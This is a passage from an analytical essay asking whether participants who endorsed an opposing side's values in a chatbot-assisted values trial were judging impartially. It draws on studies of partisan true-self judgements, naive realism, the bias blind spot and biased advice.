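A fair reply in defence of the endorsements is that two people can share a value and still rank it differently. Earl holds both discipline and curiosity. Suppose that, unlike the Earl of the earlier example, he has always put discipline first when the two conflict on a school night. If the astronomy story persuades him that curiosity should come first, he has judged against his own ranking, even though curiosity was already one of his values. Most political disagreement may be like this. Liberals and conservatives both care about harm and purity, but to different degrees. So the premise could be weakened to require only that the judge hadn't already ranked B above A. But the trial didn't record how judges ranked the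 two values before the story.

The institute's best reply is that the wiser value can be new to both sides. It accepts that Republicans and Democrats bring up slightly different values in their interviews. But it says values seem contentious partly because nobody looks for a third value that both would call wiser, and it searched the trial's data for such values. If neither the Republican nor the Democrat held value C before the survey, the values they already shared can't explain why both endorsed it, at least not directly.

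But C came from somebody's interview, so it was new to at most some of the participants. By the reasoning about common values, a card that many people find wise is also likely to describe something many people already do. Most adults have had a friend or teacher who helped them think critically about different perspectives, as participants wanted ChatGPT to do, and have tried to do the same for someone else. They may never have put this into words, so reading the card might feel like a discovery. This would fit participants' reports that the process gave them a better idea of what was important to them. Getting a clearer idea of a value one already has is worthwhile, but it is different from learning to see the merit in someone else's.

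C could still be new to both sides. A Republican who had only thought about giving the girl wise mentors, and a Democrat who had only thought about leaving the decision to her, might both come to see that she first needs help working out what she is afraid of. Neither would have endorsed the other's value, but both would have judged a new one wiser than their own. Researchers could tell this case from the friend-and-teacher case by looking for C in what each person said before reading any story. The cards alone aren't enough for this, because they can leave out much of what people said, as the Christian participant's did. If the released data include the full interviews, someone could check how many of the Republicans and Democrats in the institute's search had already described C in their own words.

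## Whether people judge a change of values by their own values and party

Even if the endorsed value is new to the judge, the endorsement is evidence of impartiality only if the third premise holds, that a judge who merely agreed would have favoured their own value. If people usually favour their own values when they judge how someone else has changed, an endorsement of another group's value needs explaining. Psychologists have tested whether people do this, using a task much like the trial's, but they asked whether a change had brought out a stranger's "true self", not whether it had made the stranger wiser.

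### Which Scrooge is the real one

Many people believe that everyone has a true self, a deeper part that makes them who they really are. *The True Self*, a review of research on this belief by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, gives the example of Ebenezer Scrooge, who changes from a miser into a generous man in *A Christmas Carol*. Readers conclude that he has discovered his true nature. But when Sandy in the musical *Grease* gives up her wholesome manner and dresses in leather, she seems to be performing for her friends' approval. An observer who disapproved of generosity might likewise think that Scrooge was a miser by nature and changed only out of fear.

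Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested whether the observer's own values make this difference. In one study, 201 people, who had to class themselves as liberal or conservative, read descriptions of eight strangers who had changed. They were asked to imagine each stranger as unlike themselves in almost every way. Four strangers changed in a conservative direction: from homosexuality to heterosexuality, from atheism to religion, from promiscuity to monogamy, and from being unpatriotic to being patriotic. The other four changed in a liberal direction: one stopped denying global warming and began supporting the environment, a sexist became egalitarian, a greedy person became generous, and one stopped vandalising abortion clinics.

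Participants said how much they agreed that something deep within each stranger had always been calling that person to the new way of life, and that the person's true self had then emerged. Liberals agreed more about the liberal changes, and conservatives agreed more about the conservative ones. The effect was small, explaining about 4% of the variation that other factors left unexplained.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the study with 803 Americans. They removed the strangers' names and genders, used a nine-point scale, and let participants call themselves independents. The effect accounted for 35% of the remaining variation. Several things had changed at once, so it is hard to say why the result differed. One possible reason is that participants also had to say after each description whether the change was liberal or conservative,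 which may have kept politics on their minds.

| Judges | Average rating of liberal changes | Average rating of conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 160 independents | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Liberals and conservatives were 1.74 points apart on the conservative changes but only 0.54 apart on the liberal ones. The choice of changes probably explains much of this difference. Conservatives, like liberals, think it's good to stop being greedy, and few of them would defend vandalising a clinic. But many liberals see nothing wrong with being gay or an atheist, so they have no reason to think that someone who stops is getting closer to who they really are. As with the trial's cards, a change that researchers label liberal or conservative may end in a value that both sides hold.

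Lee and Feldman don't report how many people in each group leaned towards agreeing, but we can estimate it if the ratings roughly follow a bell curve. About 89% of conservatives and 47% of liberals would have given the conservative changes an average rating above the middle of the scale, an own-side gap of 42 percentage points. For the liberal changes, the figures would be 79% of liberals and 67% of conservatives, a gap of 12 percentage points.

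People lean towards their own side, as premise 3 requires, but many also accept changes in the other direction. Some of that acceptance may not mean much, because people are fairly ready to see a true self in any change. In a companion study with the same participants and a slightly different question, changes for the worse, such as a good parent becoming a neglectful one, averaged 5.23, only a little below the conservatives' 5.57 for liberal changes.

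Conservatives also gave higher ratings than liberals overall (6.10 against 5.50). If the trial's researchers had compared the parties on a single transition, they might have mistaken a difference in readiness to agree for a difference in values. Including a reverse story would guard against this too.

### Good deep down, by the judge's standards

Judging that a change reveals someone's true self is different from judging that it makes them wiser, since a true self might be reckless. But the trial's definition of a gain in wisdom is close to a discovery, because the new value is supposed to clarify what was important in the old one. According to Strohminger and colleagues, people tend to see a change for the better as revealing what was already there. A judge who already prizes curiosity may therefore find it obvious that curiosity is what the disciplined narrator had always wanted.

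The true-self studies told participants only that a person used to live one way and now lives another, so participants had little to judge by except their own values. The trial's stories also included reasons for the change. A good reason could make people rely less on their own values when judging, or they could find a reason easier to accept when they like the change it supports.

In their last study, Newman and colleagues found that people assigned either a belief or a feeling to a person's true self, depending on which they approved of. It didn't matter much which of the two had produced the behaviour. Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, discusses the case of Pierpont, a Christian who was attracted to men. People who think homosexuality is wrong say his Christian convictions define who he really is, while people who see nothing wrong with it point to his desires.

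The Christian participant in the trial, who gave up her pro-choice views, could divide judges in the same way. Those who share her present view will say that she grew up, while others may say that her fear in college showed what she needed and that her church later taught her to disown it. Both groups can find support in her interview.

This affects how we should interpret goodwill between opponents. Strohminger and colleagues report that people, even misanthropes, think others are good deep down. Pacific Standard's *Belief in a Noble 'True Self' May Help Heal Our Divisions* describes research by Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara, who found that people don't regard members of rival groups as fundamentally bad. They hope that reminding people of this will lead to fairer treatment. It might, but "good" here means good by the judge's own standards. A liberal who thinks her conservative neighbour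 is good deep down may mean that he is a liberal deep down, so she can feel warmth towards him without seeing any merit in his values.

### What it costs to disagree

The character in a transition story ends up holding value B, so a judge who holds A has to credit somebody who now disagrees with them. Jung and Clifford (2025), in *Varieties of Values*, measured how much people mind such disagreement by surveying 863 people from a nationally representative American panel. Respondents first said whether they agreed with six statements, each about a different value. The conformity statement, for example, was about being obedient and respecting parents and older people. Respondents also said how strongly each answer was connected to their basic beliefs about right and wrong.

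Respondents then read about six fictional people. Each had an age, a job, a religion, a hobby and a political party or no party, and agreed or disagreed with one of the statements the respondent had just rated. They said how positive they felt about the person, how happy they would be to have them as a neighbour, and how comfortable they would feel letting them look after the house.

Jung and Clifford combined the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. People who disagreed with the respondent about the value scored 0.11 lower than people who agreed. Changing the person's party from the respondent's own to the opposing one lowered the score by 0.09. So a single disagreement over a value mattered at least as much as party did. The trial's researchers hid the party behind each value but couldn't hide the value itself, so whether judges agreed with it could still have affected their judgements considerably.

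The penalty for disagreement was larger for values that the respondent saw as moral. For house-sitting, it rose from 0.03 among people who saw no connection between the value and right and wrong to 0.13 among those who saw a very strong one. Among people who held each value, the perceived connection was strongest for caring for others. It was among the weakest for power, achievement and stimulation, and not much stronger for self-direction, meaning independent thought and action.

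The trial's best-documented transition involves values over which people easily forgive disagreement. The discipline card is partly about a sense of achievement, and curiosity is close to self-direction. Participants who calmly agreed that a parent had become wiser about homework therefore faced an easier test than stories about abortion itself would have posed.

Jung and Clifford measured liking and trust, and someone might dislike a person and still judge them fairly. But liking can affect moral judgement. In *The mere liking effect* (2018), Bocian and colleagues made participants like a stranger more through shared beliefs, mimicry or familiarity. Participants then judged the strangers they liked more to have better moral character. Familiarity isn't evidence of honesty, so at least some of these judgements followed the liking and not the evidence.

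A judge might therefore like a character who shares their value, think better of the character's morals, and call the character wiser. Neither team tested that last step. Liking could also work in the other direction. The narrator of the astronomy story is modest and pleasant, so a parent who prizes discipline may say yes because she likes the narrator, without reconsidering discipline.

### Whose authority people want to obey

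People who endorse a value often have particular people in mind. *The effect of ideological identification on the endorsement of moral values depends...* (Voelkel and Brandt, 2019) describes research by Jeremy Frimer and colleagues on obedience to authority, which conservatives usually value more than liberals do. When Frimer's team asked people to name authorities, most of those named had conservative agendas. When the authorities were liberal, liberals favoured obeying them more than conservatives did.

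Voelkel and Brandt tested whether the same is true of other moral values. They gave 542 Americans one of four versions of a questionnaire on five moral concerns, which other researchers had used to compare the real and imagined gaps between liberals and conservatives. One version was the original, and the items in the other three named liberals, conservatives and middle-class people respectively. For example, in the liberal version, "Justice is the most important requirement for a society" became a statement about justice for people who are liberal.

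The table shows how much higher very conservative people would score than very liberal people on a six-point scale, calculated from the slopes in the paper. A negative number means that liberals would score higher.

| Concern | Items about conservatives | Original items | Items about middle-class people | Items about liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Loyalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
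| Purity | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Fairness | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −1.4 |

Three of these differences are too small to distinguish from zero: authority and purity for liberals, and fairness for conservatives. On the fifth concern, care, liberals scored slightly higher whichever group the items named.

Naming a group changed the results a lot. Liberals valued loyalty more than conservatives did when the loyalty concerned liberals. Liberals and conservatives still differed when the group was neutral. The gap on authority was about half as large for middle-class people as for conservatives, and the gap on purity hardly shrank. Voelkel and Brandt conclude that liberals and conservatives hold somewhat different values, and that each side also applies its values more readily to its own people.

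In a second experiment, 416 people judged short accounts of wrongdoing, such as a student saying during a class that her professor is a fool. Conservatives condemned such disrespect more than liberals did when the professor was a conservative or had no stated politics. When the professor was a liberal, the two groups did not reliably differ.

These results make counts of endorsements hard to interpret. Suppose a Democrat reads a story about a man who learns to respect authority, and she says that he became wiser. If she pictured the authorities as public-health officials, she was being loyal to her own side, even though she seems to have endorsed a conservative value over her own. The trial's cards and stories allow this ambiguity whenever they don't say who the mentor, the expert or the community is.

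### Naming the source

Those experiments varied whom a value would protect, whereas a source label identifies who proposed it. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen tested such labels in *Party Over Policy* (2003), which asked American students to judge generous and strict welfare policies. When the students didn't know where the parties stood, liberals tended to prefer the generous policies and conservatives the strict ones. When they learned which policy their own party supported, they mostly supported it too, even if it was the kind their side normally opposes.

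Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) found something similar in a real conflict, in *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*. Israeli Jews thought less of a peace plan that Israelis had written when they were told it came from the Palestinians than when they were told it came from the Israeli government.

The trial's stories carried no party labels, which made it unusually easy to accept an opponent's value. Going by Cohen's results, many Republicans who said yes to a story that ended in a Democrat's value might have said no if it had been labelled Democratic. So the trial can show that people sometimes accept their opponents' values, but not that they do so when they know whose values they are.

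People can sometimes guess the source of a change even when its label is hidden, though. Lee and Feldman asked participants to place each change on a scale from conservative to liberal, and on average they put all eight on the side the researchers intended, without being told which was which. Participants in the trial could probably have guessed that "Informed Autonomy" leans one way and "Faith-anchored personal growth" the other. Some may have judged those cards with a party in mind, while others judged more neutral cards without thinking of a party.

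The researchers could have found out by asking people, after their verdicts, which party they thought each value came from. A Republican who endorsed a value while believing it came from a Democrat would be much closer to what the trial's admirers have in mind. But people who like a value may assume it came from their own side, so the answers would need careful interpretation. Randomly assigning party labels to the values would avoid this problem and show how much of the trial's agreement remains when people know whom they are agreeing with.

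### When a gap isn't bias

Both liberals and conservatives show partisan bias in their judgements. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2019) combined 51 experiments in which people judged the same information more favourably when it suited their politics. On average, the effect was about as large for liberals as for conservatives. Lee and Feldman's results are similar. Liberals rated changes towards their own values 1.22 points higher than other changes, and conservatives rated them 1.06 points higher.

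Baron and Jost replied in *False Equivalence* (2019). They argued that researchers had chosen the topics and materials of those experiments for other purposes, so the experiments can't show that the two sides are equally biased. The true-self studies have the same limitation, since a different set of eight changes could easily have produced a different balance. More fundamentally, Baron and Jost argued that it makes no sense to call a judgement biased without a standard for an accurate one.

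Tappin, Pennycook and Rand point out in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020) that two people who start with different beliefs can treat the same evidence in the same way and still reach different conclusions.

Suppose two parents read the astronomy story. Before reading it, the parent who lives by curiosity thinks it 80% likely that curiosity is wiser than discipline for the boy who won't do his homework, and the parent who lives by discipline thinks it 30% likely. If such a convincing story is twice as likely to exist when curiosity really is wiser, each parent should double their odds that it is. The first moves from 80% to 89% and says yes, while the second moves from 30% to 46% and doesn't. They disagree even though they gave the story the same weight.

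A biased parent would discount the story because she disliked its conclusion. She would stay at 30% and not say yes, the same verdict as the fair-minded parent who moved to 46%. To tell them apart, researchers would need to ask both parents for their probabilities before and after reading. Even then, somebody has to decide how much weight the story deserves. GPT-4 could have written a persuasive story in favour of discipline, so the existence of this one is hardly evidence, and a parent who stayed at 30% may have been the better judge.

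Neither fair-minded parent is impartial in the sense that the argument from endorsements requires. If they had lived by each other's values, they would presumably have started from each other's beliefs and given each other's verdicts. The parents seem entitled to rely on their beliefs, which may rest on years of experience with actual children, because nobody should have to forget what they know to count as impartial. But the argument still needs a verdict that doesn't depend on the value the judge holds.

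This objection doesn't refute Premise 3, which is only that people who merely agree will favour their own value. They will do that whether they are prejudiced or just consistent. But the example does show that some prior doubt and one pleasant story may be enough for someone to endorse the other value. A parent who lives by discipline but isn't sure about it might start at 40%. Doubling the odds would take her to 57%, and she would say yes, endorsing curiosity over her own value.

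Tappin, Pennycook and Rand apply the same reasoning to source labels. Changing the label on a proposal can change which loyalties it appeals to, but it also gives people information. An Israeli who hears that Palestinians wrote a peace plan may reasonably suspect that its vaguer clauses favour them, since they would know what they meant. A welfare policy that Republicans support probably has features that a short summary leaves out.

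Party labels on values cards would inform readers in the same way, by affecting which examples they think of. A Republican who learns that a card about protecting children came from a Democrat may think of gun laws instead of pornography. If he then changes his verdict, he is judging a different value. So an experiment with labels should also ask participants what a person who lives by the card would do in a particular case. If the label changes their verdicts but not those answers, party loyalty is a more likely explanation than a different reading of the card.

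### Judging somebody else's problem

The best argument that participants in the trial were less partial than usual is that the stories were about other people. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (2014), Grossmann and Kross asked some participants to think about a partner's infidelity in their own relationship and others to think about the same thing happening to a friend. Those who thought about the friend reasoned more wisely, in that they were more likely to recognise the limits of what they knew, consider other people's points of view and look for a compromise. The difference disappeared when the researchers told people to think about their own problem from a distance, as if it were someone else's.

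The trial's researchers may have asked about a fictional person for similar reasons. A mother who has fought with her son about homework all year would find it hard to admit that her approach was wrong. She could more easily say so about a stranger, and she might then see her own case differently.

However, Grossmann and Kross's experiments distanced people from their own hurt and their own interests. Participants in the true-self studies were even more distant, since they imagined a stranger unlike them in almost every way and had nothing to gain from their answer. Liberals and conservatives still judged those strangers by their own values. Similarly, a friend may give wiser advice about an affair because she isn't angry, but her advice still reflects her own ideas about marriage.

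The trial also didn't put much distance between people and the values. Because the software matched the stories to people's cards, the mother who had spent her interview defending discipline would probably read about someone who had given it up. Researchers could test whether the third person helps by giving half of such parents the story about a stranger and asking the other half to imagine making the same change themselves. If far more of the first group said yes, reading about a stranger would be making the new value easier to endorse. That could mean that distance had made the parents fairer, or that they find it easy to call a stranger wiser for giving up something they intend to keep.

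## Naive realism and the bias blind spot

These parents' own answers would be weak evidence of whether they judged fairly. Most would probably say that they had, and mean it, but a parent who judges by the value she already holds often doesn't notice that she is doing so. Naive realism helps to explain why, as does the bias blind spot, the tendency to think oneself less biased than other people.

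### Why one's own view looks like the facts

Lee Ross, who co-wrote the sandwich-board study, and Andrew Ward divided naive realism into three convictions in their 1996 chapter *Naive Realism in Everyday Life*:

1. I see things as they are, without bias.
2. Reasonable people who have the same information will agree with me.
3. People who still disagree are uninformed, irrational or biased.

Each conviction affects what people may be doing when they call a fictional parent "wiser". Suppose curiosity has guided how Irene raises her children for years. If a survey asked which value she prefers, she would know that her answer was about herself, but when it asks whether the narrator of the astronomy story became wiser, her preference can feel like an observation about the narrator.

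The second conviction leads Irene to expect that any sensible parent who reads the story will say yes too. *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, an Association for Psychological Science article that quotes Ross, traces the appeal of dialogue groups to the same expectation, that opponents who really listened would change their minds. Irene might therefore welcome the trial as a chance for other parents to learn, and see an arrow from discipline to curiosity as a sign that they did.

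Because of the third conviction, Irene needs to explain why some parents insist on discipline. She can find an explanation in the story, where the narrator used to be like them and hadn't yet learned better. Jack, who lives by discipline, can explain the narrator's change of mind in the same way. Perhaps she was just tired, or had never been consistent enough for discipline to work. Irene says yes, Jack says no, and each thinks the other has missed the point.

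Naive realism predicts an own-side gap and predicts that people on both sides will feel they have only described what they saw. *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) mentions early results from a survey in Northern Ireland that fit this. Nationalists and Unionists each thought the other side more likely to let emotion overrule reason and to distort the past in its own interest.

### Three conditions that can occur separately

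A judgement is biased if something that shouldn't affect it does. Naive realism and the bias blind spot concern how people see their own judgements. Someone can show bias, naive realism or the blind spot without the other two.

A father who admits that he is too soft on his youngest daughter is biased but not blind to it. Naive realism and the bias blind spot can also occur separately. A six-year-old who thinks that spinach is horrible, and that anyone who likes it is pretending, is a naive realist with no opinion about his own biases. A statistician who knows that her expectations shape what she sees, but believes that her training protects her better than her colleagues' training protects them, has a blind spot without being a naive realist.

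A person who claims to be less biased than average may be right, because some people are less biased. Psychologists can call the blind spot an error only because whole groups make the claim, and a group can't be less biased than its own average.

### Measuring the blind spot

Pronin and colleagues gave Stanford students short descriptions of eight biases and asked how much they and other people showed each one. The descriptions used neutral words such as "tendency". One of the eight was reactive devaluation, which means thinking less of a proposal because the other side made it. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, ran a similar survey with a larger and more varied sample. The table shows the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning more perceived bias.

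| Participants | Compared with | Scale | Own bias | Other people's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Stanford students | The average American | 1 to 9 | 5.31 | 6.75 |
| 30 students in the next year's class | The average classmate | 1 to 9 | 5.05 | 5.85 |
| 653 Americans and Canadians | The average survey respondent | 1 to 7 | 4.20 | 4.73 |

All three groups thought they were less biased than others, but not unbiased. Each average self-rating is just above the middle of its scale. Irene is therefore more likely to admit that her values affect her judgement than to deny it, but she would probably say they affect it rather less than other people's values affect theirs.

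The second class of students also rated themselves on procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take). They did not claim to be less prone to these than their classmates. People know when they are putting something off, and they find out that a deadline was unrealistic when they miss it. They get no similar evidence when they favour a proposal because their own side made it. Pronin and colleagues also took the survey to San Francisco airport, where 76 travellers filled it in for a lottery ticket. The travellers claimed to be less susceptible than their fellow passengers to biases that people rarely notice, and about equally susceptible to biases that people do notice.

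Pride could also explain the airport result, because the biases that are hard to notice were mostly the more embarrassing ones. Pronin and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations and couldn't. They think how noticeable a bias is and how embarrassing it is are connected, since people who notice an embarrassing fault try to get rid of it, and those who fail come to see it as common and forgivable.

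Voting by one's own values would be one of the biases that people rarely notice. Irene never finds out that she would have voted differently if she had raised her children by discipline.

### Denying a bias just after showing it

In a further study, Pronin and colleagues asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, including objectivity. On average across the traits, 79 rated themselves better than their peers. They then read that 70 to 80% of people do this, and chose how they thought objective measures would rate them.

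Only 19 of the 79 said that the measures would be less flattering than their own ratings. Most of the rest expected the measures to confirm their ratings, and some thought they had been too modest. If "better than average" means being in the better half, at most 46 of the 79 could have been right, so at least 33 had overrated themselves. Only 19 admitted it, so at least 14 had shown the bias, read a description of it, and denied it. They had an excuse to admit it, because they had just read that most people do the same.

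The third study tested 20 pairs of strangers, with each pair in the same room. Both people took an invented test of social intelligence, in which they matched photographs to people's descriptions of themselves. The experimenter then randomly gave one of them a score of 14 out of 18 and the other a score of 6. In 15 of the pairs, the high scorer rated the test as more valid than the low scorer did, with averages of 4.53 and 2.13 on a seven-point scale. All the participants then read about this self-serving habit and rated how much each person's score had influenced their opinion of the test. In those 15 pairs, people rated the influence on their partner at 4.30 on average and the influence on themselves at 3.57.

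Most of that difference came from the people with high scores, who gave their partners 5.00 and themselves 3.67. They may have been partly right, because the people with low scores condemned the test more strongly than the others praised it and so may have been more biased. Pronin and colleagues concede that they had no condition in which people judged a partner whose opinion matched their own, so we can't tell from the study whether people see bias in others generally or mainly in those who disagree with them.

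### Is the blind spot an artefact of the questions?

Mandel and colleagues report that a series of preregistered experiments in 2021 reproduced Pronin and colleagues' findings on the bias blind spot. Participants in Mandel and colleagues' own first experiment showed the blind spot for all 14 biases tested, but the researchers doubt that it is mainly a failure of self-knowledge.

They point out that a typical study begins by telling participants that people show a certain bias. Participants who then rate the average person may repeat what they have just read. They are freer when they rate themselves, because the description gives no information about them individually. As this explanation predicts, self-ratings varied more than ratings of others, and 74% of participants rated others above the middle of the scale, while only 50% rated themselves there.

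Neither result is strong evidence, because both would probably appear without any such effect. Self-ratings should vary more because they describe 653 different people, while ratings of the average respondent all describe the same person. And if participants think others are more biased than they are, more of them will put others above the midpoint. The explanation also doesn't fit well with the results for procrastination and the planning fallacy, which Pronin and colleagues presented in the same survey as the other biases. If participants had only been repeating the descriptions, they should have rated their classmates as more prone to these than themselves too.

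Still, the wording may account for some of the gap. The gap was smaller in the second Stanford survey, where the descriptions began with "some people" instead of "people", but that survey also asked students to compare themselves with classmates instead of Americans. If wording explains much of the gap, people are less vain about their objectivity than psychologists thought, though their sense of having judged fairly would be no more accurate.

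### Looking inward for bias

Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler argue that biased people can sincerely feel impartial because they look for their own bias in the wrong place. According to their paper *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007), people give more weight to thoughts and motives than to behaviour when looking for bias in themselves, but not when looking for it in others. Psychologists use the term "introspection illusion" for this excessive trust in what people find by looking inward.

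Mandel and colleagues describe one of the paper's experiments, in which participants read about several biases, judged either their own susceptibility or that of other Harvard students, and reported how they had decided. Those who judged themselves relied more on looking for thoughts and motives in their own minds that might lie behind the bias, while those who judged others relied more on how people generally behave.

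If someone asked Irene whether her years with curiosity affected her yes vote, she would look inward and find the boy's boredom, the narrator's exhaustion, and a memory of her own son and his telescope. She wouldn't find the thought "I want my side to win", because she never had it. Her report of her thoughts would be accurate, but it wouldn't answer the question, because her values may have determined which thoughts came to mind. To find out whether she was biased, Jack would look at her votes on several stories and notice that she said yes whenever a character moved towards freedom.

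In 2022, Mandel and colleagues knew of no replication of this experiment. They tested the idea with a wider range of biases and found more support for their explanation based on wording. But Landes and colleagues found that people follow moral advice and then deny that it affected them, which is a separate reason to distrust such accounts.

### Clever and open-minded judges

If mental ability protected people from the bias blind spot, choosing more able judges might solve the problem. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested this in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012). As in the earlier work, participants read a description of each bias and rated how prone they and an average person or student were to it. These were biases in reasoning, such as judging a decision by its outcome. Participants also reported their scores on the SAT, the American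 university entrance test, and completed measures of reflective thinking, enjoyment of thinking and open-mindedness.

Mandel and colleagues report that participants who scored higher on any of these measures had larger blind spots, meaning they thought they had more of an advantage over the average person in avoiding bias. But performance on the reasoning tasks was generally unrelated to cognitive sophistication or to the size of the blind spot.

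Later results are mixed. Scopelliti and colleagues (2015), who tested mostly social biases, found no link between the blind spot and verbal SAT scores, but a small negative link with mathematics scores. Participants in both projects reported their own scores, which is a poor method when people may overrate themselves. So we can't conclude that clever people have a larger blind spot, but these results don't suggest that experimenters could find impartial judges by picking the cleverest people.

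Open-mindedness was among the measures linked to a larger blind spot, and this link matters more for the trial. Parents who describe themselves as open to new ideas seem best suited to judging another group's values. They may be fairer than others, but they can also justify any verdict by telling themselves that they considered both sides.

### When people feel objective

Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2007) argued in *"I Think It, Therefore It's True"* that feeling impartial can itself make people's judgements more biased. In one of their hiring experiments, they prompted some men to think of themselves as objective before evaluating a job applicant. Among men who held strong gender stereotypes, those who had been prompted rated male applicants above female ones. Uhlmann and Cohen's explanation was that people who feel objective trust whatever comes to mind, including their stereotypes.

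*Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions* reports that a repeat of that experiment with male university students in Japan found no significant effects. It suggests that future work should consider how long the sense of objectivity lasts, how powerful participants feel, and whether they are men or women. One failure to replicate in a different country is a reason not to treat the effect as general, though it doesn't refute the original result.

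*Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity* provides related evidence. Participants who thought of themselves as objective preferred the younger applicant, and norms of equal treatment did not change this preference. But with these norms, participants said they had given more importance to the applicants' expertise and less to their age, so anyone relying on their explanations would have concluded that the norms had worked.

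In the trial, the request to look for wisdom could work like those norms. Parents might see their yes as a considered judgement about growth while still favouring the value they started with. The request might also make them feel objective, and so trust their first reaction more. An experiment could test this by asking half the participants to rate their own fairness before they read any stories and the other half afterwards. A wider own-side gap in the first group would suggest that feeling fair makes people less fair.

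### What participants said and how they voted

The trial's judges voted on the stories and then answered a final survey, in which large majorities said that the process was fair and had clarified their thinking. Both are evidence about the judges, but the research on self-assessment casts much more doubt on the survey answers than on the votes.

Suppose 90% of impartial judges and 80% of partial judges would say they had judged fairly. If we at first think Irene is equally likely to be either, hearing her say she was fair raises the chance that she was impartial from 50% to 53%. The exact numbers are guesses, but the reasoning holds whenever partial people feel nearly as fair as impartial ones.

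Clarity is no better, because Irene would see more clearly what she had valued for years and, if naive realism is right, would be more confident that her view was simply correct.

The students who did badly on the fake test thought it worthless but, surprisingly, 89% of the trial's participants called their value's position fair, even though they had seen a value that others judged wiser. They may have been less defensive than the students, but they also had less reason to be, because a middling place for a card about homework is less of a personal insult than a low score for social intelligence.

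It can even be a bad sign when both sides are satisfied. Pronin and colleagues warn that warring groups tend to dismiss a third party's view of the truth because each thinks the third party is biased against it. If the trial had confronted Republicans and Democrats with each other's views, we should expect complaints from both. Instead, both felt that the process represented them, perhaps because it rarely required them to face anyone they recognised as an opponent.

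A vote is different because the voter isn't reporting on herself. Irene's yes may be partial, but we can find that out from the own-side gap, which will be the same however fair the voters feel.

However, measuring the gap relies on self-description for the values card. The card comes from a chatbot interview in which people say what they attend to when they make real decisions, much as Pronin and Kugler's participants examined their own thoughts. A father may get a card about curiosity because he often thinks about it, although his children would say that he mostly checks whether they have finished. The interview includes only his version. To sort parents by what they do, researchers could ask a partner or an older child to fill in a card about them.

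The votes could also show how accurately people judge their own impartiality. After each verdict, researchers could ask participants whether they would have given the same answer if they had always lived by the other value. In the invented case of the loyal groups, no more than 50 judges in 100 could have reached the same verdict either way. If 85 claimed that they would have, at least 35 would be wrong. Researchers could then compare the own-side gap among people who claim impartiality with the gap among those who admit that their values played a part. If the gap were much smaller among those who claim impartiality, feeling impartial would be useful evidence of being so.

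### What the blind spot can't prove

The bias blind spot concerns how people rate themselves against others. The studies show that groups of people claim more objectivity than all their members can have, but not which members are wrong. Sceptics therefore can't infer from the blind spot that a participant who feels fair was probably biased. In five of the 20 pairs who took the fake test, the two strangers didn't show the self-serving pattern.

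Irene's claim to be impartial would count against her only if partial people made that claim more often than impartial people do. Without evidence of that, her claim should barely change our opinion of her verdict.

Sceptics can have a bias blind spot too. Someone who reads about Republicans endorsing a Democrat's value and immediately sees flattery, confusion or a leading story is finding bias in other people, which the research suggests we all do readily. The sceptic may be right, but feeling clear-sighted about the trial is no better evidence than Irene's feeling of fairness. Pronin and colleagues recommend that adversaries assume the other side is as honest as they are, but no more so, and readers of the trial could assume the same about its participants.

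Naive realism gives some support to the judgement of people who voted against their own value. Its three convictions would lead us to expect Jack to think he already saw the matter as it was, and so to see the narrator, who came to disagree with him, as misled. If Jack instead says that the narrator became wiser by giving up discipline, one possible explanation is that he recognised something in curiosity that he had missed.

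However, naive realism makes people resist disagreement only when they notice it. In the trial, Jack read about a tired stranger who took up astronomy, without being told that anyone disagreed with him. He may not have connected her routines with his own timetable. If so, saying yes didn't contradict anything he was defending. He may also have already valued curiosity, or gone along with a persuasive narrator. In either case, naive realism would have given him no reason to say no.

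Naive realism does not rule out changing one's mind either. People who are persuaded usually think that they now see things as they are and that they were uninformed before. If the story moved Jack, he may become as sure of curiosity as he was of discipline, and as puzzled by parents who still favor discipline. His vote would still have gone against the value he held when he began reading, but he might be no more impartial the next time someone asked him.

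## How much a judgement against one's own side proves

When Jack, who lives by discipline, says the narrator of the astronomy story became wiser, his answer seems to count for more than the same answer from Irene, who has favoured curiosity for years. Most people share this intuition. A mother who says her son started the fight is easier to believe than one who says he didn't. The intuition is sound and can be roughly quantified, but a judgement against one's own side is strong evidence only under certain conditions, and the trial's votes met few of them.

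### Advice from a hawk

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert published a model of how a rational decision maker should use imperfect advice. He showed that, under certain reasonable circumstances, she should seek out advice biased towards her own view, even if it is no easier to get than other advice and she does not value bias for its own sake.

An invented example shows how this can be rational. A minister thinks a military operation has a 70% chance of success, and she has time to consult only one of three advisers. The first, a hawk, recommends every operation that would succeed and half of those that would fail. The second, a dove, opposes every operation that would fail and half of those that would succeed. The third is neutral and is wrong a quarter of the time, whether the operation would succeed or fail.

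| Adviser | Chance of success if the adviser says "go" | Chance of success if the adviser says "don't" | How often the minister decides correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 82% | 0% | 85% |
| Neutral | 88% | 44% | 75% |
| Dove | 100% | 54% | 70% |

The dove's advice is no use to her because success is still more likely than failure even when he says "don't", so she goes ahead either way. The hawk is the most useful because his "don't" is conclusive, whereas the neutral adviser's would still leave a 44% chance that the operation would have worked. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Calvert's model to foreign policy and argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser warns leaders of harmful consequences in a way that a neutral adviser can't.

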